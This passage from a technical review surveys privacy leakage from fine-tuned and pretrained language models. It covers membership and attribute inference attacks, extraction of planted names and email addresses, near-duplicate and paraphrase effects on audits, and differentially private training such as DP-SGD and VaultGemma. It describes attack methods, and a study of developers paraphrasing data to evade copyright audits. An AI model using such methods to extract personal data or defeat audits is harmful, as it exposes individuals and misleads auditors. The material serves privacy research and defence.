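Fine-tuning lacks most of the conditions that protect pretraining data. The data set is small, training often makes several passes over it, and the attacker may have the public model that the developer started from, which is an excellent reference model. Fine-tuning data is also likely to include the most sensitive records, for instance when a hospital adapts a public model to its own notes.

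Anyone who fine-tunes a public model knows exactly which texts it was fine-tuned on. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) used this knowledge to train a small classifier, with examples from ten models and three collections of text. The classifier learned to recognize how the token probabilities for a text change when a model trains on it. They then tested it on models it had not encountered before. On seven models with the standard transformer design, its average AUC was 0.908. It detected 37.5% of the training texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 17.1% at a rate of 0.1%. An attack based only on the fine-tuned model's loss had an AUC of 0.622 and detected 3.6% at the 1% rate. The classifier worked even better on three models with quite different designs.

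Repeated training passes also have a large effect on membership inference. In *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, Tao and Shokri (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts containing artificial personal information. Their attack had an AUC of 0.644 after one pass and 0.822 after four.

They also asked which tokens reveal that a text was in the training data. Their data set marks the tokens that contain personal information, so they could score these separately. A text's overall score correlated only weakly with the score for these tokens, and they scored slightly lower on average than the rest. Two of the ten most strongly memorized texts contained no personal information. In a separate test on news articles, however, the names of people and artworks were among the most strongly memorized tokens.

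A membership score for a whole document does not reliably show what a model reveals about a person. The score may be high because the model memorized stock phrases, and it can be low for a long document even if the model memorized the one name in it. A tester studying attribute inference would want the scores of the tokens that state the attribute.

### A model that never trained on the answer

*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of leakage without any training to copy. It studies on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. The student writes its own answer to a question, and training moves its probabilities at each token toward the teacher's. The teacher can see a reference answer, such as a doctor's confidential notes on the case, but the student can't, and nothing in the training rewards the student for reproducing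 that answer.

Lu and colleagues trained fifteen student models on mathematics problems, medical examination questions and programming tasks. An attack that measured each student's loss on the reference answers did little better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.56. They then sampled new answers from the student and compared the answers' token probabilities with those from eight similar models trained without the records being tested. This attack had an average AUC of 0.875.

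So a test based on the answer's fixed wording found almost nothing, while text the student generated revealed which records the developer had used. However, the attacker needs to know a lot, including the question, the reference answer and how the developer trained the student. The result also concerns the whole record. Because the student was trained on the question itself, its behaviour may reveal that the question was in the training data without revealing anything about the confidential answer.

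### When a near-copy triggers the test

Near-copies strengthen memorization and can also make a membership test identify the wrong document. A test normally sets its threshold using texts unrelated to the training data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, examined what happens when the training data doesn't include the tested document but does include a slightly different version of it.

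They tested four cases, in which the model trained on the document, on near-copies of it, on both or on neither. In one experiment they fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model many times on news articles, using 200 articles that had near-copies elsewhere in the collection. They set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 1% of unused articles. The test flagged 99.7% of unused articles when their near-copies were in the training data. On Wikipedia text with a smaller model, near-copies raised the rate of false detections from 1.4% to 81%. Neither experiment showed such an increase for control texts without near-copies.

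The overall error depends on how common near-copies are. If one unused article in ten has a near-copy in the training data, the test flags

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 99.7\% \approx 10.9\%$$

of all unused articles, about eleven times as many as intended. Removing near-duplicates before training did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues deleted those above a standard similarity limit and retrained the model, but the less similar versions that remained still caused false detections for more than 90% of the articles they affected.

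How serious this is depends on what the tester wants to know. A publisher who has to prove that a developer used one particular file can't rely on such a test. A person named in an article has less reason to care which version the developer used, because the near-copy usually contains the same facts. For that person, the test should distinguish a model trained on some version of the article from a model trained on none, and it did this very well for the news articles, with an AUC of 0.98. A positive result can therefore still indicate harm even if the exact document was not in the training data.

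### Paraphrasing the training data

Membership tests can also give a low score to a document whose content the developer used. Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in training documents, and the attacks then classified the edited documents as unused, often more confidently than they classified documents that really were unused. A substituted word is usually less probable than the original, so it may raise the loss by more than the model's weak memorization of the passage lowers it. The edited documents still contain most of the information in the originals.

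A developer can create the same mismatch by rewriting the data before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (January 2026) considered a company that wants to hide its use of copyrighted text. They had language models paraphrase documents from five sources, generated several candidates for each section, and kept the one that best preserved the meaning while changing the wording. The first version kept names, numbers and dates, and the second removed them. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on each version and tested whether membership inference attacks could recognize the original documents.

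The table gives averages over the five sources for the strongest attack, which compares the model with a reference model. The last column shows how other language models rated the fine-tuned model's answers to questions about the material. In these experiments, fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights.

| Text used for fine-tuning | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | Answer score |
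|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 | about 1% | 47.8 |
| Original documents | 0.88 | 17.2% | 49.5 |
| Paraphrases | 0.71 | 5.8% | 52.8 |
| Paraphrases without names, numbers and dates | 0.60 | 2.4% | 49.1 |

Paraphrasing the training text while keeping its facts reduced the detection rate by two thirds. But membership inference still worked to some extent, reaching AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 when fine-tuning changed all the model's weights.

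Ertan and colleagues cite the answer scores as evidence that the models retained the content. This is weak evidence, because the scores differ by only a few points and the model trained on text without names, numbers or dates did about as well as the one trained on the originals. The scores must therefore reflect something other than particular facts, perhaps the style of the answers. The number of facts the models learned from the paraphrases remains unmeasured.

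Still, the attack in this experiment became less successful even though the developer had removed no facts from the training text, so a low membership score can't show that the facts are gone. If a clinic rewrites "The patient tested positive for HIV" as "She carries the virus that causes AIDS" before training, an attack that scores the original sentence may fail, but the model can still learn the diagnosis. Likewise, if membership inference turned out to be less successful against a model trained with ParaPO, the change in wording alone could explain the result.

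Ertan and colleagues propose scoring several paraphrases of a document instead of only the original, but they did not test this. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that its success would depend on how heavily the model had trained on the text. When they replaced the near-copies of news articles with paraphrases that shared almost no wording, the test flagged 10% of the absent originals at a threshold meant to flag 5%, so training on one wording had little effect on the test's results for another. But in a separate experiment, where GPT-2 made several passes over its fine-tuning data, an attack could tell with an AUC of 0.89 whether that data had included paraphrases of a text, even though the text itself was absent.

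## Personal facts recovered from language models

In *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*, Sander, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that recite their training text better also reveal more personal facts. They fine-tuned language models on invented biographies, trained them to follow instructions, as chatbot developers do, and then tried several ways of extracting the personal details. Models that had memorized the biographies better word for word did not necessarily reveal more in a chat. Details were easier to extract from models that were better at processing what they had learned, even if those models were smaller. Some attributes were also easier to extract than others.

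Reciting a text and answering questions about it are different tasks. Suppose a biography reads "Lena Hart was born in Graz, studied law and works as a notary in Linz." A model that has memorized the sentence can complete it from the first few words, because each word helps it predict the next. The question "What is Lena Hart's job?" leaves out the birthplace and the degree, which always came between the name and the job in training. "Who is a notary in Linz?" reverses the order. A model might complete the sentence perfectly but fail both questions. A copying test would rate that model as less safe than one that answers both questions but never reproduces the sentence.

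Jagielski (2024) argues in *NYC Privacy Day Fall 2024 Talk Notes* that neither training data extraction nor membership inference measures privacy directly. Jagielski would prefer a measure of how much a model learns about what is unique to a person.

Copying and question answering can still be correlated. Zhao and colleagues tested whether models would produce their invented drugs when given the start of a patient's record and when asked a question, and for one of their two models the correlation between the two results was 0.84. They compared different ways of training the same model, whereas Sander and colleagues also compared models that differ in how well they process knowledge. Zhao and colleagues did not test ParaPO, which seems especially likely to break this correlation because it rewards new wording for the same facts.

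### Biographies planted at random

Sander and colleagues planted biographies in fine-tuning data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues built the *Hubble* models to study personal facts, among other things, in pretraining data. In ordinary web text, famous people appear on many pages, often in simple sentences that any model would predict well, so it is hard to tell whether repetition or predictability explains why a model can produce a fact about them.

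The researchers therefore invented people and randomly assigned each person's biography to appear in the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference in what the model reveals about them must come from the number of copies. To keep these counts accurate, the researchers removed 7,540 web documents that matched their planted texts. The planted texts, which also included book passages and test questions, made up at most 0.08% of the training data in total. For comparison, the researchers trained a second set of models without any planted texts.

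Each biography gives a person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a long random identification code. To test whether the model could recover a missing fact, Wei and colleagues either had it generate the fact or compared the probabilities it assigned to ten candidates (15 for email addresses). They varied how much of the biography the prompt contained, from all the other facts down to the name alone.

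Repetition had a large effect. The table shows how well an attack based on the model's loss could distinguish planted biographies from those left out, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

A model of the same size trained on only 100 billion tokens needed fewer copies to memorize the planted text. When the prompt contained most of the biography, attacks on this model recovered the missing fact almost every time after 16 copies. The same was true of real biographical passages from European Court of Human Rights judgments. The larger training set contained the same planted texts, so adding other data reduced leakage without any change to those texts.

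Accuracy dropped considerably when the prompt gave only the name. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) likewise found that even limited knowledge of a person's circumstances can make an attacker much more successful.

Recovery also depended on the type of fact. With only a name and nationality in the prompt, the models picked the right occupation from ten candidates less than half the time, even for biographies with many copies, although they did almost perfectly on most other attributes. Email addresses were easy to recover with every kind of prompt. The models could generate the identification code after the full biography, but from the name alone they never did and continued with a generic statement. A tester who used only one kind of prompt could therefore conclude that the code had leaked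 or that it was safe, depending on the prompt.

An outsider could still recover personal details from models trained on many different paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. At high levels of repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was more accurate on questions that gave only a name than the model trained on exact copies. Wei and colleagues suggest that varied wording builds a stronger memory of the meaning. A developer who rewords each record several times before training to prevent recitation could therefore make the facts easier to look up by name.

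### Remembering a person and guessing well

A model can answer correctly without having learned anything from a person's record. The models trained without the biographies could guess some people's nationality from their names, a population-level inference based on how common each name is in different countries.

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) examines whether attacks on trained models do more than imputation, which fills in missing values from general patterns, as statisticians do when people skip a survey question. A record has the form $(v, t)$, where $t$ is the sensitive attribute and $v$ is the person's other attributes. An attribute inference attack predicts $t$ from $v$ using the model, while imputation predicts $t$ from $v$ using similar records but not the model. Imputation is a harder baseline to beat than always guessing the most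 common value, because it uses everything the attacker knows about the person.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its notes. An attacker knows the age and medicines of 200 of the hospital's patients and tries to infer which of them have epilepsy. The table gives invented results for three approaches.

| What the attacker uses | Patients classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Similar records from another hospital, without the model | 170 |
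| A model trained without these 200 patients' notes | 176 |
| The hospital's model | 180 |

The attack on the hospital's model is right 90% of the time, compared with 85% for imputation. The attack is right about ten more patients, six of them because the model has better general knowledge of medicine. Only the other four answers come from the patients' own notes and count as information leakage. Those four patients might take medicines that are misleading, such as an epilepsy drug taken for migraine.

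The imputation baseline tests whether the model helps the attacker at all, while the leave-one-out comparison uses a model trained without the notes to test whether the notes are the reason. Where training that second model would take too much compute, researchers can plant facts that nobody could guess, such as the invented drug names or the coin flips that Annamalai and colleagues used to test synthetic tables.

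In the *Hubble* biographies, the researchers drew dates of birth, email addresses and identification codes at random, but chose birthplaces and universities to fit the nationality. Recovering an email address is therefore better evidence of memorization than recovering a university, which a model could guess from the nationality. The researchers also left some biographies out of the training data at random. A model trained on the other biographies assigned these omitted ones a higher probability than a model trained on none did, because it had learned how such biographies usually read. Comparing planted biographies with omitted ones in the same model cancels out this general learning.

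### Names that the model only read

Much of the personal data in fine-tuning is irrelevant to the task. A hospital might train a model to write follow-up plans from discharge summaries. The summaries name patients and doctors, but the plans don't, so training doesn't reward the model for producing names. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such names leak anyway, using 26,306 German discharge summaries, 2,553 German pathology reports and about 30,000 artificial financial documents in seven languages.

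The attack prompts the model with the 50 tokens before a name and checks whether it continues with that name. A stronger version adds the name's first letter. The table shows how often the stronger attack, using greedy decoding, recovered a name from the discharge summaries. The number of different names is in brackets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
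| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |

The summaries are private, so the original models had presumably never seen them. The names they got right were probably common or easy to guess from the prompt, so the middle column serves as an imputation baseline. Compared with this baseline, fine-tuning raised the count for four models and lowered it for the three largest. Llama 3.2 1B produced the same number of different names but repeated them far more often. The counts are small for a data set with thousands of names.

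A lower count doesn't prove that a model leaks nothing, because fine-tuning could make the model worse at guessing common names while it memorizes a few rare ones. A fairer test would check whether the fine-tuned model recovers particular names that the original model could not. In the model whose probabilities Szep and colleagues plotted, fine-tuning did make the true names considerably more probable, but the model may also have learned which names are common at this hospital.

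The researchers also counted every generated name that occurred anywhere in the data set, even if it was wrong for the prompt. When prompted without the first letter, Qwen3 1.7B produced 9,185 such names after fine-tuning and 3,272 before. Because the model produced thousands of matches before it had seen the records, this count is weak evidence about any particular patient. The names that occurred most often in the discharge summaries did not always leak most. A name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Llama 3.2 1B produced it. The researchers suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times higher.

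Szep and colleagues compared four defences:

- Differentially private training cut the looser count of names in the discharge summaries by more than 60%, more than any other method. But it was unstable, and its models sometimes repeated themselves.
- An unlearning method called UnDial makes chosen names less probable after fine-tuning. The researchers applied it to one set of names and tested it on others.
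- DPO trained the model to prefer a passage with the names masked over the original passage.
- Regularization applied the unlearning step during fine-tuning, alternating it with ordinary training. The model stayed useful but kept more of the names.

UnDial and DPO gave the most consistent results across data sets. They did much better than the other two methods when the attacker sampled 32 outputs for each prompt instead of taking one by greedy decoding. Combining differential privacy with DPO worked about as well as differential privacy alone under greedy decoding, but worse than DPO alone under sampling.

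In the preference-training experiments on names, the preferred text omits the personal detail, unlike ParaPO's paraphrases, and leakage of names fell after training. But a name is a string, like a phone number, and the experiments did not test whether an outsider could still learn a named patient's illness.

A developer can also remove names before training, but this leaves other facts in the data. When Zhao and colleagues replaced names, telephone numbers and addresses in their patient records with placeholders, the fine-tuned models still learned the invented drugs about as well as after ordinary training. The filter didn't remove the drugs because they aren't identifiers. This result may overstate the danger, since a model that never saw the patient's name can't have learned who takes the drug. Someone who knows the patient's other medicines and conditions might still link the drug to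 the patient.

### When one person's data exposes another's

The information a model leaks about someone can depend on other people's records. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. At regular intervals, they prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of unrelated web text and looked for the addresses in its output.

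Some addresses appeared soon after the model had trained on them, and some of these later disappeared. Others appeared only after the model had trained on further data that did not contain them. This delayed appearance, called assisted memorization, accounted for up to a third of the extracted addresses.

To test whether the later text caused these addresses to appear, the researchers repeated the later training with different text, seven times for each of four addresses. The addresses became extractable in only about 36% of these runs, so the later text made a difference. The researchers then took 177 addresses that had appeared late, removed all later text containing the names in them, and trained again. Only ten still appeared. For example, if a model has trained once on the address of an Anna Keller and later trains on text about other Annas and other Kellers, it learns the parts of her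 address better and may start to produce the whole address.

Adding more people's addresses to the data made the model memorize up to 7.5 times as many of the others. Removing addresses could also make it memorize others that it had not memorized before. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) had reported the same effect for machine learning models in general in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, where removing the records most vulnerable to an attack made previously safe records vulnerable to it.

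This complicates the leave-one-out comparison. Keller's address may be safe in one data set and leak in another, although her record is the same in both. If a developer retrains a model because someone asked for their data to be deleted, an earlier test that found Keller's address safe no longer applies. The method of deletion matters too. When Wei and colleagues tried to make a trained model unlearn half of the biographies it had seen 256 times, the model also became worse at recalling the other half, which makes it less useful but doesn't expose anyone new.

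The effects of training order can also be hard to predict. In the *Hubble* experiments, planted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of pretraining left no measurable trace by the end, and the researchers recommend placing sensitive data early in training. But Borkar and colleagues saw forgotten addresses return when later text shared words with them, so the results of a test at the end of pretraining may not hold after fine-tuning.

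Even training on harmless facts can have this effect. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes an experiment with three models of 8 to 671 billion parameters that had memorized email addresses from the archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. After the researchers rewarded the models for correctly answering factual questions that involved no personal data, the addresses were easier to extract. The models never produced decoy addresses that were absent from their training data, so they were recalling real addresses rather than just guessing more. Their reasoning and their tendency to refuse requests hardly changed, so the usual pre-release checks would not reveal the problem. The result fits the finding by Sander and colleagues that models better at using knowledge leak more, though the experiment covered only exact email addresses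 from one archive.

### Inference from text in the prompt

A model can also reveal facts about a person who appears nowhere in its training data. Suppose someone writes on an anonymous forum that they spend their lunch breaks by the Alster and their daughter starts secondary school next summer. Anyone can paste the post into a chatbot and ask about the author. The Alster is a river that forms a lake in central Hamburg, and German children usually start secondary school at about ten, so the model can suggest that the author works in Hamburg and is probably between 30 and 55.

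*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to this use of language models. It threatens privacy because a stranger can infer personal facts from thousands of posts, which once took a patient human reader, even if the posts contain no name or address. But it isn't information leakage from training data. The model would make the same inference from its knowledge of Hamburg and of German schools even if the developer had never trained it on anything by or about the posts' author. Filters against copying, the goldfish loss, ParaPO and differential privacy all leave that knowledge in place.

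Protection has to start with the text. Staab and colleagues have since used language models to anonymize text. Zhao and colleagues describe this approach as looking for details that could identify someone in context and replacing them according to the risk. Removing only names and addresses from the forum post would leave the clue "by the Alster", which such a tool might change to "by the water".

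In an intermediate case, the training data contains the clues but not the conclusion. Wei and colleagues planted chats between people who had each been given an invented personality, such as a keen dancer who dislikes country music, but left the descriptions of these personalities out of the training data. Given a username and ten descriptions, the models chose the right description hardly more often than chance. They did better at choosing the right username from ten for a given description, with a best result of 34%, compared with 10% by chance, when the chat had appeared 64 times. An improvement that depends on the person's own chat is information leakage, even though the training data contained no sentence of the description to copy. This leakage was much weaker than the leakage of facts the biographies stated outright.

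### How common such leaks are

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* and argue for a broader view of privacy risks from language models. They sort incidents into five types, only one of which is the reproduction of training data. Another is the direct leakage of chats, which happens when users don't understand what they agreed to or when someone breaks into the provider's systems. An intruder can read stored chats even if the model has memorized nothing. They also include documents that a system retrieves while answering a question, which may never have been in the training data.

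Mireshghallah (2025) wrote in the slides for a talk that verbatim memorization of pretraining data is "not a big deal", but that non-verbatim memorization of fine-tuning data can be. The main risk comes from short, frequently repeated phrases in fine-tuning data.

Other writers consider leakage from trained models a minor problem. *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a paper from a law-and-economics think tank, collects low rates of copying from several studies. Recent large models reproduced about 1% to 4% of tested passages. An early attack on GPT-2 confirmed 604 copied passages in more than 600,000 outputs, or about 0.1%. For several open models, between 0.03% and 1.4% of outputs contained recoverable training text. Stout adds that people with many web pages about them are most at risk, and that a model is unlikely to reproduce something about a private individual that appeared once.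 Help Net Security's *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown* reports a similar conclusion by Josep Domingo-Ferrer, a co-author of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*.

The pretraining experiments largely support Stout. An attack could barely recognize a *Hubble* biography that had appeared once among 500 billion tokens. Support for Stout is weaker in fine-tuning, where Borkar and colleagues extracted email addresses that a model had seen exactly once, without knowing the surrounding text. Both sides agree that data set size and repetition matter a great deal, but they disagree about which risks deserve attention.

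Stout's figures can't show how much models reveal about people. As Stout acknowledges, the tests mostly cover ordinary text, not personal information. The figures are also shares of outputs or test passages, not of people. Suppose a hospital's model reveals the diagnoses of 20 of its 50,000 patients to anyone who asks about them by name. Testing the model on randomly chosen patients would give a rate of 0.04%, but an employer who asked about one of those 20 would get the diagnosis.

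## Differentially private training of language models

Output filters, the goldfish loss and ParaPO all target wording. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change the model, whatever words the model later uses. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. When Tran and colleagues tried a membership attack on fine-tuned models, DP-SGD reduced the attack's success to near chance, while the goldfish loss barely affected it.

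### Clipping, noise and accounting

Each step of ordinary training calculates a gradient from a batch of examples. The gradient has one number for each weight and shows how to change the weights to lower the loss. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so move the weights a long way. DP-SGD changes each step of training.

1. The program builds the batch at random, including each training example with the same small probability.
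2. It calculates a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example and clips it, which means shrinking it to a length of $C$ if it is longer. If $C$ is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every entry of the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$.
4. It divides the result by the expected batch size $B$ and uses it to update the weights.

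$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes training a Google model with a billion weights in this way, with $\sigma$ at 0.61 and about 518,000 examples in each batch. Over a billion weights, the noise has a total length of about 19,000$C$. If all the clipped gradients in a batch pointed the same way, their sum could have a length of up to 518,000$C$, so a pattern that many examples share can survive the noise. With 1,000 examples in a batch, the sum could never exceed 1,000$C$, far less than the noise, which is why private training needs very large batches.

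The noise alone doesn't hide a single example very well. An attacker who knew every other example could look only along the direction of the target's gradient, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.61$C$ and the target can shift the sum by $C$. Choosing batches at random provides much of the remaining protection, because most batches don't contain the target. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens amount to roughly 12.7 billion examples, so any one of them had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch.

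Each update still reveals a little, and VaultGemma's training took 100,000 updates. The privacy loss of an update is the logarithm of how many times as probable that update was with a given example in the data as without it. The loss is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so it partly cancels out over many updates, and adding up an epsilon for each would greatly overstate the total. A program called an accountant calculates the distribution of the total loss. No epsilon is a strict limit on the loss, because bell-curve noise occasionally takes extreme values, so the definition of differential privacy needs a small allowance $\delta$. The probability of any set of outcomes with the example in the data may then be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability without the example, plus $\delta$.

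Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, warn that different accounting methods for converting the total privacy loss into an epsilon can give substantially different values for the same procedure.

The differential privacy guarantee applies to the trained weights, so it holds even against someone who downloads the model and queries it any number of times, as long as no later step uses the training data again. A filter that blocks verbatim copying breaks this condition because it checks outputs against that data.

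### What epsilon allows an attacker

The definition puts a limit on membership inference in one step. For a given record, let $S$ be the set of trained models that would lead an attacker to answer "this record was in the training data". If the record was in the data, the probability that training produces a model in $S$ is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

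$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2, $\delta$ is negligible and the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 1%. The attack can then detect at most $e^2 \times 1\%$, or about 7.4%, of the training records. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were in the training data, the attacker would correctly flag at most 74 of them and wrongly flag about 990 others.

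Applying the definition to the models that lead the attacker to answer "not in the data" gives a second limit, which is stricter at high false positive rates:

$$\text{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \text{FPR} - \delta)$$

Under differential privacy, an attacker guessing whether a record was in the training data, with even odds beforehand, can be right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time, or 88% at an epsilon of 2. At an epsilon of 8, which researchers often use for fine-tuning, the guarantee would allow an attack to detect nearly every training record at a false positive rate of 0.04%. Real attacks usually succeed much less often than the guarantee allows, but at that epsilon the evidence that a model resists them has to come from experiments.

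### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its training data is the same as that of Google's earlier Gemma 2 and consists mostly of English web pages, code and scientific articles. The privacy guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most about one in nine billion. It protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, which are the privacy unit.

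To test for copying, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, prompted the model with 50 tokens of each and compared the next 50 with the original. They counted exact matches and outputs that differed by no more than 10%. All the earlier and later Gemma models they tested had memorized some passages, but they detected no memorization in VaultGemma. They didn't report a membership or attribute inference test, but VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee limits both kinds of leakage for any single sequence.

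Training with differential privacy considerably reduces a model's performance. The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in per cent, with those of Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but was trained without differential privacy, and those of the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
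| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, put the gap at about five years of progress. Some of the gap may exist because Gemma 3 is a newer generation with a different training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma's factual accuracy in texts about science was 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2.

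The low trivia score is partly to be expected, because DP-SGD doesn't distinguish private facts from obscure public ones. If only a few sequences mention the winner of a minor battle, that fact is as hard for the model to learn as a patient's diagnosis would be.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a language model larger than VaultGemma that was pretrained from scratch with differential privacy. Apertus, the Swiss model family trained with the goldfish loss, has a version 70 times VaultGemma's size. Private fine-tuning has been used on larger models than VaultGemma. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has used it to fine-tune models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. Sinha (2026) presented a procedure that companies can use to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data in the June talk *Private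 Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

### Facts in many records, and people larger than a record

Sinha and McKenna explain that, with sequence-level protection, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact" if the fact occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide it if many sequences mention it. The first claim slightly overstates the protection, because at an epsilon of 2, an attacker who thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain sequence was in the training data could in principle raise that estimate to 45%.

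The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition, because the exponent grows with the number of sequences. The developers' mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and they counted each copy as a separate unit. For a document with seven copies, the exponent is 14, and the model's outputs may be over a million times as probable as they would be without the document. Documents from most sources appeared at most twice, which gives a factor of up to about 55. The guarantee is also weaker for a long document, which spans several sequences, and for someone who has posted on a forum for years, whose posts may span hundreds.

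A developer can choose a larger unit to protect, such as all of a user's data together, which Sinha and McKenna say would be better wherever it is clear which data belong to which user. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer chats could treat each customer's chats as one record and clip their combined gradient. But this protects people as authors, and the model can still learn about a person from what several others write. If ten newspapers with different publishers report a man's conviction, limiting each publisher's influence still lets the model learn of the conviction from all the articles together.

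Protection in practice can be much better than the formula guarantees. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and telephone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times, and then prompted four small models with the text that came before each one. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B revealed at least half of the items that had appeared ten times, and Gemma 3 1B revealed at least half of those that had appeared 50 times. With DP-SGD at an epsilon of 5, the exponent for 50 copies would be 250, so the guarantee offers no protection. Yet none of the models trained this way revealed any of the items, even those that had appeared 50 times.

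The experiment also tested clipping without noise. Llama then revealed half the items after 50 repetitions instead of ten, and Gemma 2 did so after 20, but Gemma 3 still revealed half at 50. Clipping alone can delay extraction, but adding noise prevented it in this experiment. VaultGemma never revealed half the items, even after ordinary fine-tuning. Its private pretraining may have made it less prone to memorizing, or it may be a weaker model that learns less from any text.

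Noor and colleagues counted only outputs that contained the whole address or number, so their result doesn't show whether a diagnosis repeated in 50 notes would stay hidden.

### Private fine-tuning of a public model

Most developers who use differential privacy start from a public model trained without it and apply DP-SGD only to their own data. The guarantee then compares the fine-tuned model with one fine-tuned without a given record. If that record was also on the public web, both models may already contain information from it, which the guarantee does not cover. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues point out that private fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model memorized earlier.

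In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026), Marek, Rossi and colleagues tested whether similarity between the pretraining and fine-tuning data matters even without such overlap. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, which had been pretrained on the Pile, on six data sets. One came from the Pile's training data and three from parts of the Pile held out of training. The other two, English chats and German Wikipedia text, differ more from the Pile. The table shows the AUC of their strongest membership attack, averaged over four ways of fine-tuning.

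| Fine-tuning data | No privacy | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books used in pretraining | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Books held out | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Computer code held out | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Enron emails held out | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| English chats | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| German Wikipedia | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that data closer to the pretraining data leak more at the same epsilon, and that actual overlap does not increase leakage further. The two sets of books leaked equally, which fits the second conclusion. This attack gives little support to the first, because at an epsilon of 8 the chats leaked as much as the Enron emails, and only the German text stands out.

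The AUCs in the right-hand column are also too high to reflect only leakage from private training. Swapping a training text with an unused one changes two records, so differential privacy limits the odds that the training text scores higher to $e^{2\varepsilon}$, as long as the training and unused texts are otherwise alike. At an epsilon of 0.1, the AUC should be at most about 0.55, but every figure in the column is higher. The excess may come from other differences between the training and unused texts, or from the attack's reference model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on another part of the same data.

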